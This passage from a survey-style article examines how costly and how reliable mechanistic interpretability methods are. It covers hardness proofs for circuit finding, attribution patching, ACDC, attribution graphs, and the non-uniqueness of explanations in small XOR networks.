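| Whether the output survives every ablation of a few neurons from a chosen set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| A quasi-minimal circuit (defined below) | Fast method exists | Unknown |

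The class #P contains the counting versions of problems in NP, and coNP contains problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly. A fast method for any problem hard for either class would again imply that P = NP.

A sweep that removes one neuron at a time finds every neuron whose removal changes the output, but testing every larger combination takes a number of runs that grows as a higher power of n. Adolfi and colleagues proved that ablation is fixed-parameter intractable in the size of the combination, so no general method, even one that uses the weights, can stop that power from rising as researchers look for larger combinations.

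For patching, they used a different graph problem, finding a small dominating set. A dominating set is a group of vertices such that every other vertex has an edge to at least one of them. The corresponding network contains a neuron for each vertex, and patching some of these neurons changes the output only if their vertices form a dominating set. The four-vertex graph above becomes a network of 17 neurons. Patching only the neuron for A changes the output, because A has an edge to every other vertex. Patching only the neuron for C does not. In a graph where no single vertex has edges to all the others, patching any one internal neuron has no effect, so a full sweep of single neurons would give only zeros and would not show which neurons to combine.

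Sufficient circuits are even harder to find if they have to work on all inputs. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but a network with 100 binary inputs has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible inputs. The search for a circuit therefore includes a second search for an input on which the circuit fails. Adolfi and colleagues believe this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a test set and then fails on other inputs. It probably does contribute, but many such failures have a simpler explanation, which is that nobody tested the circuit on those other inputs.

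Counting matters because more than one circuit may be sufficient for the same behaviour. The four-vertex graph has two triangles, A–B–C and A–B–D, and each corresponds to exactly one eight-neuron circuit. A researcher who found either circuit could confirm that it reproduces the behaviour and present it as the explanation without knowing about the other. In general, counting such circuits is at least as hard as finding one, and restricting the search to shallow networks does not make counting feasible.

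Adolfi and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can get arbitrarily close, in percentage terms, to the size of the smallest sufficient circuit for one input. The proof doesn't rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest, which many researchers would gladly accept. Their result for patching is stronger because it rules out every fixed ratio. Even a fast method that always found a set at most a hundred times larger than necessary would contradict the assumption behind fixed-parameter intractability.

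### What remains feasible

Ramaswamy looked for weaker questions that researchers can answer quickly, as did Adolfi and colleagues. Their main example is the quasi-minimal circuit, a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron that researchers know to be essential, meaning that removing it from the circuit breaks the behaviour. The rest of the circuit may contain any number of useless neurons.

To find one, researchers list the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one after another. The behaviour is intact at the start and gone at the end, so at some point a single removal must eliminate it. Researchers can find such a point by repeated halving. They remove the first half of the list together and test the network. If the behaviour survives, they continue the search in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Each test halves the remaining stretch, so n neurons need about log₂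 n tests. Ramaswamy puts the number at about 37 for a brain of 100 billion neurons, whereas he estimates that most animals do not live long enough for one test per neuron. For Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron components, the number would be 32.

In the 11-neuron network, suppose the list of vertex and edge neurons begins with the edges A–D, B–D and A–B. Three tests are enough to show that the behaviour survives when A–D and B–D are removed, but not when A–B is removed as well. The result is a circuit of nine neurons in which A–B is essential. It still includes the neuron for vertex D, which no longer does anything.

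This fast method gives only a weak guarantee. If the input neuron were first on the list, the method would return the entire network, which shows just that the network needs its input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients to put neurons that seem unimportant at the front of the list, which makes a small circuit more likely but cannot guarantee one. The same halving method works for patching, where it finds a set of neurons that produces the other prompt's output and one neuron in the set whose restoration undoes the effect.

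Adolfi and colleagues use quasi-minimal circuits to explain the mixed record of ACDC, a well-known program that tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal hardly changes the behaviour. Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved intractable, but they think it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why its results are useful, and also why some of its circuits contain superfluous parts, fail on other inputs or vary with the settings. They did not check this interpretation against circuits that ACDC had found.

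One-at-a-time pruning also achieves more than this interpretation suggests. Researchers can go through the network repeatedly until every remaining component is essential, meaning that removing it alone breaks the behaviour. This takes at most n(n + 1)/2 tests, or 10,440 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. By contrast, a quasi-minimal circuit is only guaranteed to have at least one essential component. But pruning can still end with a circuit that is larger than necessary. In the 11-neuron network, it might leave all four vertex neurons and the edges A–C, A–D and B–C. Removing any of these neurons breaks the behaviour, yet the circuit has nine neurons and the smallest has eight. To reach the smaller circuit, researchers would have to put back a neuron they had already removed.

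Researchers can also check for redundancy if they already have a short list of suspected components. For instance, they may want to know whether any combination of 12 particular heads is responsible for a behaviour, since some heads can take over when others fail. Testing every subset of the 12 requires 4,096 runs, or about four seconds for GPT-2 small at a thousand runs a second. A list of 30 components would require about a billion runs, or 12 days. The total time depends mainly on the length of the list, and the size of the rest of the network only affects how long each run takes. For a guarantee that covers all inputs, the proof by Adolfi and colleagues also requires the network to have few input neurons. The method does not help researchers draw up the list, so a component they never suspected stays untested.

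Researchers can also quickly search for neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another by recording activity, without any interventions. They can then ablate each neuron they find to test whether it affects the behaviour, which adds little computation.

### How far the proofs apply to trained networks

All of these hardness results concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, every fast method fails on some instances, but most instances might still be easy. The proofs use networks that researchers designed by hand to be difficult. These networks encode graphs, and training may never produce anything like them.

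Ramaswamy acknowledges this caveat, but finds it worrying that his difficult circuits look so simple, since they only turn a stimulus into a response. He expects circuits with more complicated tasks to be at least as hard to understand. He also showed that the questions remain intractable when the circuits are more like real brains. He broke up large cliques and added neurons, some of them inhibitory, with enough one-way connections to make two-way ones a small share of the total. These changes show that the difficulty does not depend on one unnatural feature, but they don't establish that real brains are difficult, because each circuit still has an arbitrary graph at its centre, and nobody knows whether evolution or training builds circuits like that.

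Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about the structure of trained networks to assume that it helps, and that the experimental evidence so far counts against this assumption. They cite studies in which existing methods found circuits that did not match the network's behaviour, were larger than necessary or changed with the details of the analysis. This is weak support for intractability, because poor methods would produce the same results on easy problems. Their argument about redundancy, one kind of structure that might help, is more convincing. If a network contains many circuits for the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one of them, but researchers then have to decide between competing explanations.

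One of their theorems partly answers the worst-case objection. On widely held assumptions, no fast method can solve any of the hard problems correctly in all but a small number of cases at each problem size. The number of possible networks grows exponentially with size, so a method that failed on one network in a hundred would have far more failures than this. The theorem therefore does not rule out such a method, which would be very useful. Settling whether one exists would take an analysis of typical trained networks, which Adolfi and colleagues propose as future work.

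The proofs also describe how computational cost grows with network size, but GPT-2 small has a fixed size. A theorem about networks in general cannot establish that this particular model lacks a shortcut. The results still give researchers good reason not to expect a shortcut that works on every network.

Critics can also object that the proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, whereas current language models are transformers. Adolfi and colleagues answer that transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results bear on searches for circuits of neurons in transformers. Their answer seems right for general methods, since a method that worked on every transformer would have to work on those whose attention heads do nothing, leaving only the multilayer perceptrons. The results are less relevant to studies that treat whole attention heads as components, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2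 small.

The binary output is a more serious gap. The 11-neuron network computes 3 and its eight-neuron circuit computes 1, and they agree only because the final step turns both results into 1. Interpretability researchers usually measure a continuous quantity, such as the probability of the right answer, and accept a circuit that reproduces most of it. Adolfi and colleagues note that many of their proofs do not need the final step, and that allowing continuous values makes some problems in computer science easy and leaves others just as hard. But they leave open whether researchers could quickly find circuits whose output only has to be approximately correct, which is close to what researchers look for in most experiments.

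An NP-complete problem may be solvable in practice, even if trained networks are among the difficult cases. Researchers can translate any such problem into a question about whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and existing programs often answer such questions quickly. Adolfi and colleagues recommend trying this for sufficiency, ablation and patching on given inputs. This approach is not available for sufficiency on all inputs, which they proved to be complete for a class above NP. The formula also has to describe everything the network computes, so for now the approach is realistic only for models much smaller than Chinchilla.

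More recent work borrows tools from neural network verification, a field that tries to prove how a network behaves over a whole range of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find circuits with several kinds of guarantee. One is that the circuit agrees with the network throughout a continuous region of inputs, which no finite number of test runs could establish. Another is that the circuit still agrees when the patched values vary within a continuous range. A third concerns minimality, in several senses. In experiments on vision models, these circuits had substantially stronger robustness guarantees than circuits found by standard methods. The results are compatible with the proofs of intractability, which do not rule out success on particular networks. Researchers can sometimes replace sampling with proof, although a guarantee for one region of inputs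 is much weaker than a guarantee for all inputs.

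## The view that fast estimates plus checking are enough

Proofs about every possible network matter less to a researcher who only wants to find the few components of one network that most affect a behaviour. That researcher has limited compute and needs to use it on the components most likely to matter. Kramár and colleagues observe that many case studies have traced complex behaviours to a small part of the model. If that pattern holds, nearly all the runs in a full sweep test components with negligible effects. A fast estimate that picks out a few hundred candidates, followed by an actual intervention on each one, could produce the same short list with a tiny fraction of the compute.

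Nanda recommends this approach in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project he worked on at the AI company Anthropic. He treats the estimates as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then check by activation patching or stricter methods. Checking exposes components that only seemed important, so he worries much more about important components that the estimates miss.

### How gradients estimate every effect at once

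Let f(v) be the measure L on prompt x when researchers set component c to v. In this notation, the effect of activation patching is

effect(c) = f(c(x′)) − f(c(x))

To find f(c(x′)) exactly, researchers have to run the network again. They can estimate it, however, from the slope of f at the original value c(x). If d = c(x′) − c(x) is the change that the patch makes, a Taylor expansion gives

f(c(x′)) = f(c(x)) + f′(c(x)) · d + ½ f″(c(x)) · d² + …

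Attribution patching keeps the slope term and drops everything after it. Subtracting f(c(x)) from both sides leaves

estimate(c) = (c(x′) − c(x)) · ∂L/∂c

where ∂L/∂c is the gradient on prompt x, meaning the rate at which L changes as c changes.

Suppose a neuron has the value 2.0 on the Barcelona prompt and 1.5 on the Beijing prompt, and its gradient is −0.4. The estimated change in L is (1.5 − 2.0) × (−0.4) = 0.2. Since L is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, the patch should multiply the probability of "Spain" by about 0.82, which would lower it from 0.9 to 0.74, for example. If a component consists of several numbers, as a head's output does, researchers multiply the change in each number by that number's gradient and add up the products. The estimate is most accurate when the patch makes a small change, or when the rest of the network responds almost in proportion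 to the change.

The speed comes from the way computers calculate gradients. A backward pass starts at the output and finds how L responds to each value in the last layer. It then moves back one layer at a time. If a₁, a₂, … are the values in one layer and b₁, b₂, … those in the next, then

∂L/∂aⱼ = Σᵢ (∂bᵢ/∂aⱼ) · (∂L/∂bᵢ)

The sum covers every way aⱼ can influence the next layer, and it reuses gradients that the backward pass has already calculated. One backward pass therefore produces the gradient of every internal value. Training requires the same calculation, because the gradients of the parameters depend on the gradients of the internal values.

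Attribution patching takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts, to store every component's two values, and one backward pass on x. Since the backward pass counts as two forward passes, the total is about four forward passes, however many components there are. Each neuron then needs only a subtraction and a multiplication. Nanda uses the example of GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small and has 48 layers and 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, so attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. For Chinchilla's neurons on a 1,024-token prompt, it replaces 2.7 billion runs with the equivalent of four. Estimates for 120 prompt pairs would take the equivalent of 480 runs.

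Nanda found the approximation decent for small components such as head outputs, and bad for large ones such as the whole residual stream at one position. Kramár and colleagues also expect it to work better for small components, and suggest that researchers who patch whole layers may prefer ordinary activation patching. This helps because small components are the ones too numerous to test individually. Some researchers use the estimates even when they save almost no computation. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate the method on an image-reconstruction network with six layers. They estimate the effect of removing each layer's output and keep the three highest-scoring layers, although six ordinary ablations would have given the true effects.

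### Ranking by estimate and patching the leaders

Kramár and colleagues built a procedure around this idea. Researchers estimate the effect of every component, sort the components by estimate, and then work down the list with real activation patching, one component at a time, in a second stage called verification. If a component has a large estimate but no real effect, researchers find this out in one run and can discard it. But they may never reach a component whose real effect is large if its estimate is small, because it sits far down the list.

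Kramár and colleagues compare methods by counting the forward passes needed to verify the K components with the largest true effects, including the passes spent on the estimates. A perfect ranking would need K passes. Suppose a network has a million components and K is 10. If the estimates place all ten within the first 40 positions, the total is about 44 passes. If nine are near the top but the tenth is in position 50,000, the total rises to about 50,004. Patching in random order would take about 909,000 passes on average, because the last of ten randomly placed components usually comes near the end of the list.

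The comparison included several other ways to decide which components to patch first:

| Method | How researchers choose what to patch first |
|---|---|
| Brute force | They take the components in random order |
| Blocks | They divide the components into random groups of equal size, patch each group as a whole, and start with the members of the groups that had the largest effects |
| Hierarchical | They do the same with groups inside larger groups |
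| Subsampling | They patch many random subsets, and compare the average result when a component was in the subset with the average when it was not |
| Attribution patching | They sort the components by the gradient-based estimate |

In the ideal case, where only one component out of 2.7 billion has any effect, grouping can find it in about 60 runs by repeatedly splitting the remaining candidates into three groups. In real networks, however, many components have some effect, and the grouping methods and subsampling work only if the effects of components patched together roughly add up.

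Kramár and colleagues ran the comparison on four openly available language models from the Pythia family, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. The components at each position were single neurons in some experiments and the queries, keys, values and outputs of each attention head in others. All the alternatives improved on brute force, and attribution patching clearly outperformed the grouping methods and subsampling. An improved version, AtP\*, was better still at finding components that the basic estimates had missed, although its extra backward passes required more computation at the start. When the researchers required the methods to find only 90 per cent of the top components, the results showed that only a small minority of components were badly missed.

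Two of the prompt pairs came from tasks that earlier studies had traced to fairly distinct sets of components, which may have made the estimates look better than they usually are. The researchers therefore also tested two unrelated snippets of ordinary text, where patching disturbs many things at once. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective there. It also still performed well when they averaged over 120 pairs of sentences about people's names and 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

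These results are strong evidence for the models and prompts in the study, but the design limits how far they generalize. To score a ranking, researchers must know which components really have the largest effects, which requires the large-scale measurements that attribution patching is supposed to make unnecessary. They can do this for a short prompt in a model of 12 billion parameters, but hardly for a long prompt in a model the size of Chinchilla. Attribution patching kept its advantage as model size increased thirtyfold, so it is unlikely to fail suddenly in somewhat larger models. Kramár and colleagues expect their results to carry over to other model families, but they do not rule out different behaviour in the largest models.

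The compute measure also leaves out the decision of when to stop checking. It counts the runs needed to reach the last of the true top K, but a user who does not already know the true effects cannot tell when they have reached it. They have to stop when the budget runs out or when the measured effects become small, and in either case important effects could remain further down the ranking.

### Testing connections

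Researchers study edges to learn how important components work together, which a list of those components does not show. An edge is a connection through which one component's output becomes part of another's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLP layers, input and output, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

ACDC, the pruning program that Adolfi and colleagues linked to quasi-minimal circuits, was an early attempt to automate the search for important edges. Conmy and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Researchers choose a task, a set of components and a threshold. The program starts at the output and works backwards, testing each component's incoming edges one at a time. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from a contrasting prompt. If this changes the model's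 output by less than the threshold, the program permanently removes the edge. Otherwise, it keeps the edge. Removed edges stay patched during later tests, so the program tests each edge in the circuit that remains at that point, whereas a sweep tests every component in the intact network. The result can therefore depend on the order of the tests as well as on the threshold.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), ACDC rediscovered circuits that researchers had previously found by hand, including the one GPT-2 small uses to choose the right name. ACDC needs a separate forward pass for each edge it tests, which for GPT-2 small means at most 32,491 passes per prompt pair, or about half a minute at a thousand passes a second. But the number of edges grows with roughly the square of the number of components. Testing Chinchilla's 3.4 trillion pairs of neurons in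 different layers would take over a thousand times as many tests as a single sweep, even before counting positions in the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) notes that ACDC's developers mainly used heads and MLP layers as components so that the search would finish in a reasonable time.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with gradients. Their method, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in what an edge carries by the gradient at the receiving end, and keeps the k edges with the largest scores. It needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as before. ACDC's computation, by contrast, grows roughly quadratically with the number of components, because it needs one run per edge, though Syed and colleagues call the growth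 exponential. Edge attribution patching also has to multiply two vectors for each pair of components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that even in a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters, with each MLP layer as one component, these multiplications take more computation than producing the vectors.

Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits had already been found by hand. They scored each method by how well it separated edges inside the known circuit from edges outside it, over a range of circuit sizes. Edge attribution patching scored best on two tasks and ACDC on the third. This was surprising because, on the one task where they checked, the estimates from edge attribution patching matched the true effects of patching poorly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large on average. But estimates can get the size of many effects wrong and still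 rank most of the important edges near the top. Running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the edges that remained gave better results than the estimates alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend this combination. Kramár and colleagues use the same two-stage procedure for components.

More recent results show that circuits can perform poorly if researchers skip the second stage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching that combines gradients from several points between the two prompts' values. In models with over 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered between 79 and 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered between 2 and 15 per cent. Ranking edges independently can leave gaps in a circuit. The edge into a head may rank high enough to be included while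 every edge out of it falls just below the cutoff, so the head cannot affect the circuit's output.

This does not contradict the earlier comparison, which scored agreement with hand-found circuits and did not require the selected edges to work on their own. A list with nearly all the right edges but missing one essential edge would score well on the 2023 test and could fail the 2026 one. EAP-IG might also have done better if it had been allowed more edges than ACDC needed. Still, running a finished circuit takes only one forward pass per prompt, so the computation required is a poor reason not to check it. Even circuits that pass such tests are usually incomplete. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

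Researchers still regularly use gradient-based scores. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses EAP-IG for all its circuit experiments. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 extension that finds circuits for individual prompts, including complex questions in ordinary language.

Edge pruning, introduced in 2024, avoids ranking edges by a single estimate. It gives each edge an adjustable number m between 0 and 1, and lets the edge carry

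m × (original value) + (1 − m) × (value from the contrasting prompt)

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, then adjusts all these numbers together to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible to zero. The edges whose numbers stay near one form the circuit. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt pair, regardless of how many edges there are. A 2026 method applies the same idea to components of several sizes, from whole blocks down to single neurons.

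Barez and colleagues report that these methods usually find smaller circuits than ACDC or edge attribution patching. Because the search adjusts the numbers together, it can also respond to some interactions that ranking edges separately misses. But the result depends on random choices during optimization and on settings such as the learning rate, so two runs can produce different circuits, and neither is necessarily the smallest.

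### Attribution graphs

Since 2025, researchers have also used gradients on a modified copy of the network. They first train cross-layer transcoders, extra networks that imitate the model's MLPs. A transcoder uses many units called features to represent what an MLP does. Only a few features are active at a time, and they are usually easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and later ones. Researchers then replace the MLPs with the transcoders, run a prompt, and calculate how strongly each active feature influences each later one. The result is a map of influences for that one prompt, called an attribution graph.

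Circuit Tracer, the method that Barez and colleagues describe, calculates the influence of feature s on a later feature t as

A(s → t) = zₛ · Σ_ℓ (rₜ · J_ℓ wₛ,ℓ)

Here zₛ is the activation of s, and wₛ,ℓ is the vector that s adds at layer ℓ for each unit of activation. J_ℓ describes how attention heads and the residual stream carry that vector to the place where t reads it, and rₜ is the pattern t responds to. The sum covers every layer before t that s can write to. One backward pass from t gives the influence of all earlier features on t, so a graph with 5,000 active features needs about 5,000 backward passes, even though it has millions of possible connections.

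Attribution patching approximates a curved function by its slope. Circuit Tracer instead makes the relationship between features linear. It holds the attention patterns and the scaling of the residual stream at their values on the prompt, and stops gradients from flowing through the MLPs in between. In this frozen copy of the model, the input to each feature is a linear function of the earlier features, so the gradient gives their direct influence exactly.

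The result is still an approximation. The transcoders reproduce the MLPs imperfectly, and a graph that holds attention patterns fixed cannot show why a head attended to one word rather than another. Barez and colleagues warn that a graph may cover only part of the mechanism, and that researchers have to prune or group its many features and connections to make it understandable. Training the transcoders also takes considerable computation, although researchers can reuse them for any number of prompts.

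In 2025, Anthropic's researchers applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They used the graphs to form hypotheses, then suppressed or activated features in the model to see whether the output changed as expected. Like Nanda's proposal, this method combines a map that takes little compute with a limited number of real interventions, though the components and mathematics differ.

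### What the case assumes

Checking catches errors only among the components that are checked. Someone who verifies the 10,000 highest-ranked neuron components of Chinchilla on a long prompt still relies on estimates alone for the other 2.7 billion. Fast estimates plus checking are therefore enough only if important components rarely rank low. The Pythia results support that for most components, but Kramár and colleagues also found two kinds of situation in which gradient-based estimates miss a large effect. They devised fixes for both, and a statistical test for what the fixes miss.

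The case also depends on researchers being able to judge components one at a time. Nanda acknowledges that attribution patching holds everything else fixed and is badly suited to studying how several components interact. He defends it as a faster version of the first pass researchers already make, and argues that it mostly fails where activation patching also fails. This is a reasonable defence of the estimates, but it does not help when the true individual effects are misleading. In the patching example from Adolfi and colleagues, only combinations of neurons change the output, so verification would confirm that every neuron's individual effect is zero.

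## The view that testing everything would still not settle the explanation

With unlimited computing power, researchers could test every combination of neurons, so no interaction would go untested. Some researchers doubt that this would be enough to explain a network, mainly because several incompatible explanations can fit a complete set of results. They also point out that an intervention may put a network into a state it never enters in normal use, and that some systems may have no separate parts to assign functions to.

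### A network small enough to test completely

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations of networks small enough for them to check the candidates exhaustively. Each candidate had to specify an algorithm and the neurons that carry out each step. The researchers borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if only one candidate meets the agreed standard.

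Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. More than one algorithm does this. A network could compute "at least one input is 1" and "the inputs are not both 1", then check that both are true. It could also compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true. Both algorithms give the correct output for all four possible inputs, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which it uses.

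One common strategy is to locate a circuit first and then work out what it computes. The network has 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible circuits, each made by keeping some connections and deleting the rest. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network and accepted the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then searched each of these for logic gates that its neurons might be computing. For each neuron, they chose a cutoff, treated activations above it as 1 and the others as 0, and checked whether some gate would produce those values from the values of the neurons feeding into it. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

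The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its intermediate steps. Here the test is a form of activation patching, in which researchers make the corresponding change in the algorithm each time they patch a neuron. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is

IIA = (input pairs on which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all input pairs)

XOR has four possible inputs, which form 16 ordered pairs. Méloux and colleagues accepted a match between an algorithm and the network's neurons only if every step had a perfect score of 1. They tried two algorithms and found 159 such matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

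### How different the explanations are

These counts overstate the disagreement. For a second XOR network of the same shape, Méloux and colleagues found 59 circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and they list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two of the 24 differ only in the output neuron's gate, and each neuron has the same value, 0 or 1, under both interpretations on each of the four inputs. If P and Q are the two neurons that feed into the output neuron, one interpretation has it compute "not P" and the other "Q but not P". These gates give different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, which no input causes. The list contains only six sets of cutoffs, so the 24 interpretations form six groups of four, and the members of a group differ only in this way.

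A researcher could tell "not P" from "Q but not P" by setting both neurons to 0 and reading the output, but the standard for interpretations did not include that test. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from interventions that nobody ran, and complete testing might remove that part.

The six groups differ in which activations they treat as 1. Q is least active when both inputs are 1, more active when both are 0, and most active when exactly one is 1. An interpretation that allows only two values has to merge the middle level with one of the others. If the cutoff between 0 and 1 is below the middle level, Q computes "the inputs are not both 1". If it is above the middle level, Q computes XOR. Further tests would not decide between these descriptions, because both fit the same three levels. A description with three values would avoid the choice.

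Starting from algorithms gives a similar result. Of 56 logical formulas for XOR, four matched the second network perfectly, in 12 different ways. Two of the four are the same algorithm with the labels reversed, since one assigns "both inputs are 1" to a neuron's active state and the other assigns it to the inactive state. But some matches differ in more than labels. The step "at least one input is 1" fits either of two neurons in the first layer, and both pass every patching test in the standard.

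The circuit counts also include some repetition, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. After all these deductions, the first network has far fewer than 45,543 distinct explanations, but nothing in the results suggests that it has only one.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique. They consider a pragmatic position, on which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Explanations at different levels of detail can also coexist without conflict, but Méloux and colleagues excluded this kind of variety by comparing only explanations of the same type for the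 same behaviour.

For readers who want a single explanation, they discuss stricter standards. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. Another option is to require several independent kinds of evidence.

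How much uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the 85 circuits can be used to predict the XOR network's answers. But disabling the circuit behind a behaviour may not remove it, because another circuit may still produce it. Localization also suffers, since saying that one neuron performs a step is misleading if the evidence supports a different neuron equally well.

### Interventions that create unnatural states

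Patching can put a network in an unrealistic state even though the replacement values come from real runs, because values that are realistic individually may not be realistic in combination. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two neurons whose joint activations fill a disc of radius r around a centre. One real state lies at the far right of the disc and another at the top. If a researcher takes the first neuron's value from the state at the far right and the second neuron's value from the state at the top, the new state is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc.

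They prove that if the natural states form a convex region, patching every combination of neurons between every pair of states is certain to create unnatural states, unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes. A smaller set of tests might happen to avoid creating them.

Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three common methods. The first adds the average difference between two kinds of state. The second replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that describes activations in terms of a few active features at a time. The third, Boundless DAS, is a version of distributed alignment search. It learns which directions in a layer's activations correspond to a variable in a proposed algorithm and patches only those directions. With all three methods, the altered states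 differed from natural ones more than natural states differed from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods invalid.

Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies a state h by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 has no effect on the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. Others activate parts of the network that are normally silent. In one constructed example, four numbers feed three neurons:

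n₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if n₁, n₂ or n₃ is above zero. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates n₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates n₂. The natural states for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of them. No natural state activates n₃.

A researcher who wants to turn B into A might add the difference between the two averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to A. But n₁ and n₂ are still zero, and the change comes entirely from n₃, which plays no part in any natural A. The experiment seems to confirm the researcher's account of how the network recognizes A, although the network produced the answer through a different mechanism.

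An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third answer, C, and a value supplied by the context. The intervention produces A as intended when that value is below 0.75, but between 0.75 and 1 it produces C, which the unaltered network never does in that range. Finding every such case would require testing every context, which they consider infeasible.

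Their remedy is to add a penalty while distributed alignment search is learning which directions to patch. For each intervention, they average natural states that have the variable values the patched state is supposed to have. The penalty grows with the distance between this average, h_CL, and the patched state ĥ:

penalty = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The second term rewards states that point in the same direction as the average. In the Boundless DAS experiment, a small weight on the penalty made the patched states more natural without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues then tried a variant that penalized only the directions that matter for the answer, using a small classifier and artificial data. The distance from the natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The learned directions also worked better on classes left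 out of training.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that staying closer to natural states reduces the risk of activating a silent route but does not eliminate it. They also have no general way to tell harmful departures from natural states from harmless ones. The remedy is further limited when explanations compete, because researchers need an algorithm that says which variables the network represents before they can choose the natural states to average. Two groups with different algorithms would therefore aim for different averages.

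Setting P and Q to 0 together and observing the output neuron could distinguish "not P" from "Q but not P", but this is an unnatural state that the network never reaches on any of the four inputs. The two interpretations are equally correct if an explanation only has to describe normal operation, but the test would decide between them if it has to describe what the network would do under any intervention. Researchers therefore have to choose which kind of explanation they want before they can say whether the results are complete.

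### Systems without separate functions to find

The 85 circuits at least assign steps to particular neurons. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that some good explanations in systems neuroscience, which studies large networks in the brain, do not assign functions to parts. Philosophers known as mechanists hold that biologists explain a system by identifying its parts, what each part does and how they are organized. Silberstein and Chemero take localization and decomposition to define this kind of explanation. Because some explanations in systems neuroscience use neither, they conclude that mechanists must stretch their definition or accept that there are counterexamples.

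Research on schizophrenia is one of the disputed cases. Some neuroscientists suspect that the effects of schizophrenia depend on how far the brain's wiring has a small-world pattern, in which neighbouring regions are densely connected and any two regions are only a few steps apart. This is a property of the whole network, and many different changes to individual connections can leave it the same. Experimenters can still intervene on it, at least in a simulation. Silberstein and Chemero write, "There is nothing that says the knobs being tweaked must be structural components". If they are right about such cases, testing single regions one at a time would miss the explanation. Testing every combination might miss it too, unless somebody sorted the results by wiring pattern.

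Zednik (2018), in *Models and Mechanisms in Network Neuroscience*, replies that organization has always been part of what mechanists mean by a mechanism. He proposes that a wiring pattern belongs to the mechanism if changing the pattern changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the pattern. Simulations of schizophrenia support the first condition, because altering the wiring pattern disrupts synchrony between neurons in a way typical of patients. Comparisons of patients' brains with those of healthy people support the second, but only indirectly, since nobody in those studies changed the behaviour experimentally. Zednik still calls the explanation mechanistic, but he concedes that it may not be a list of parts with their functions.

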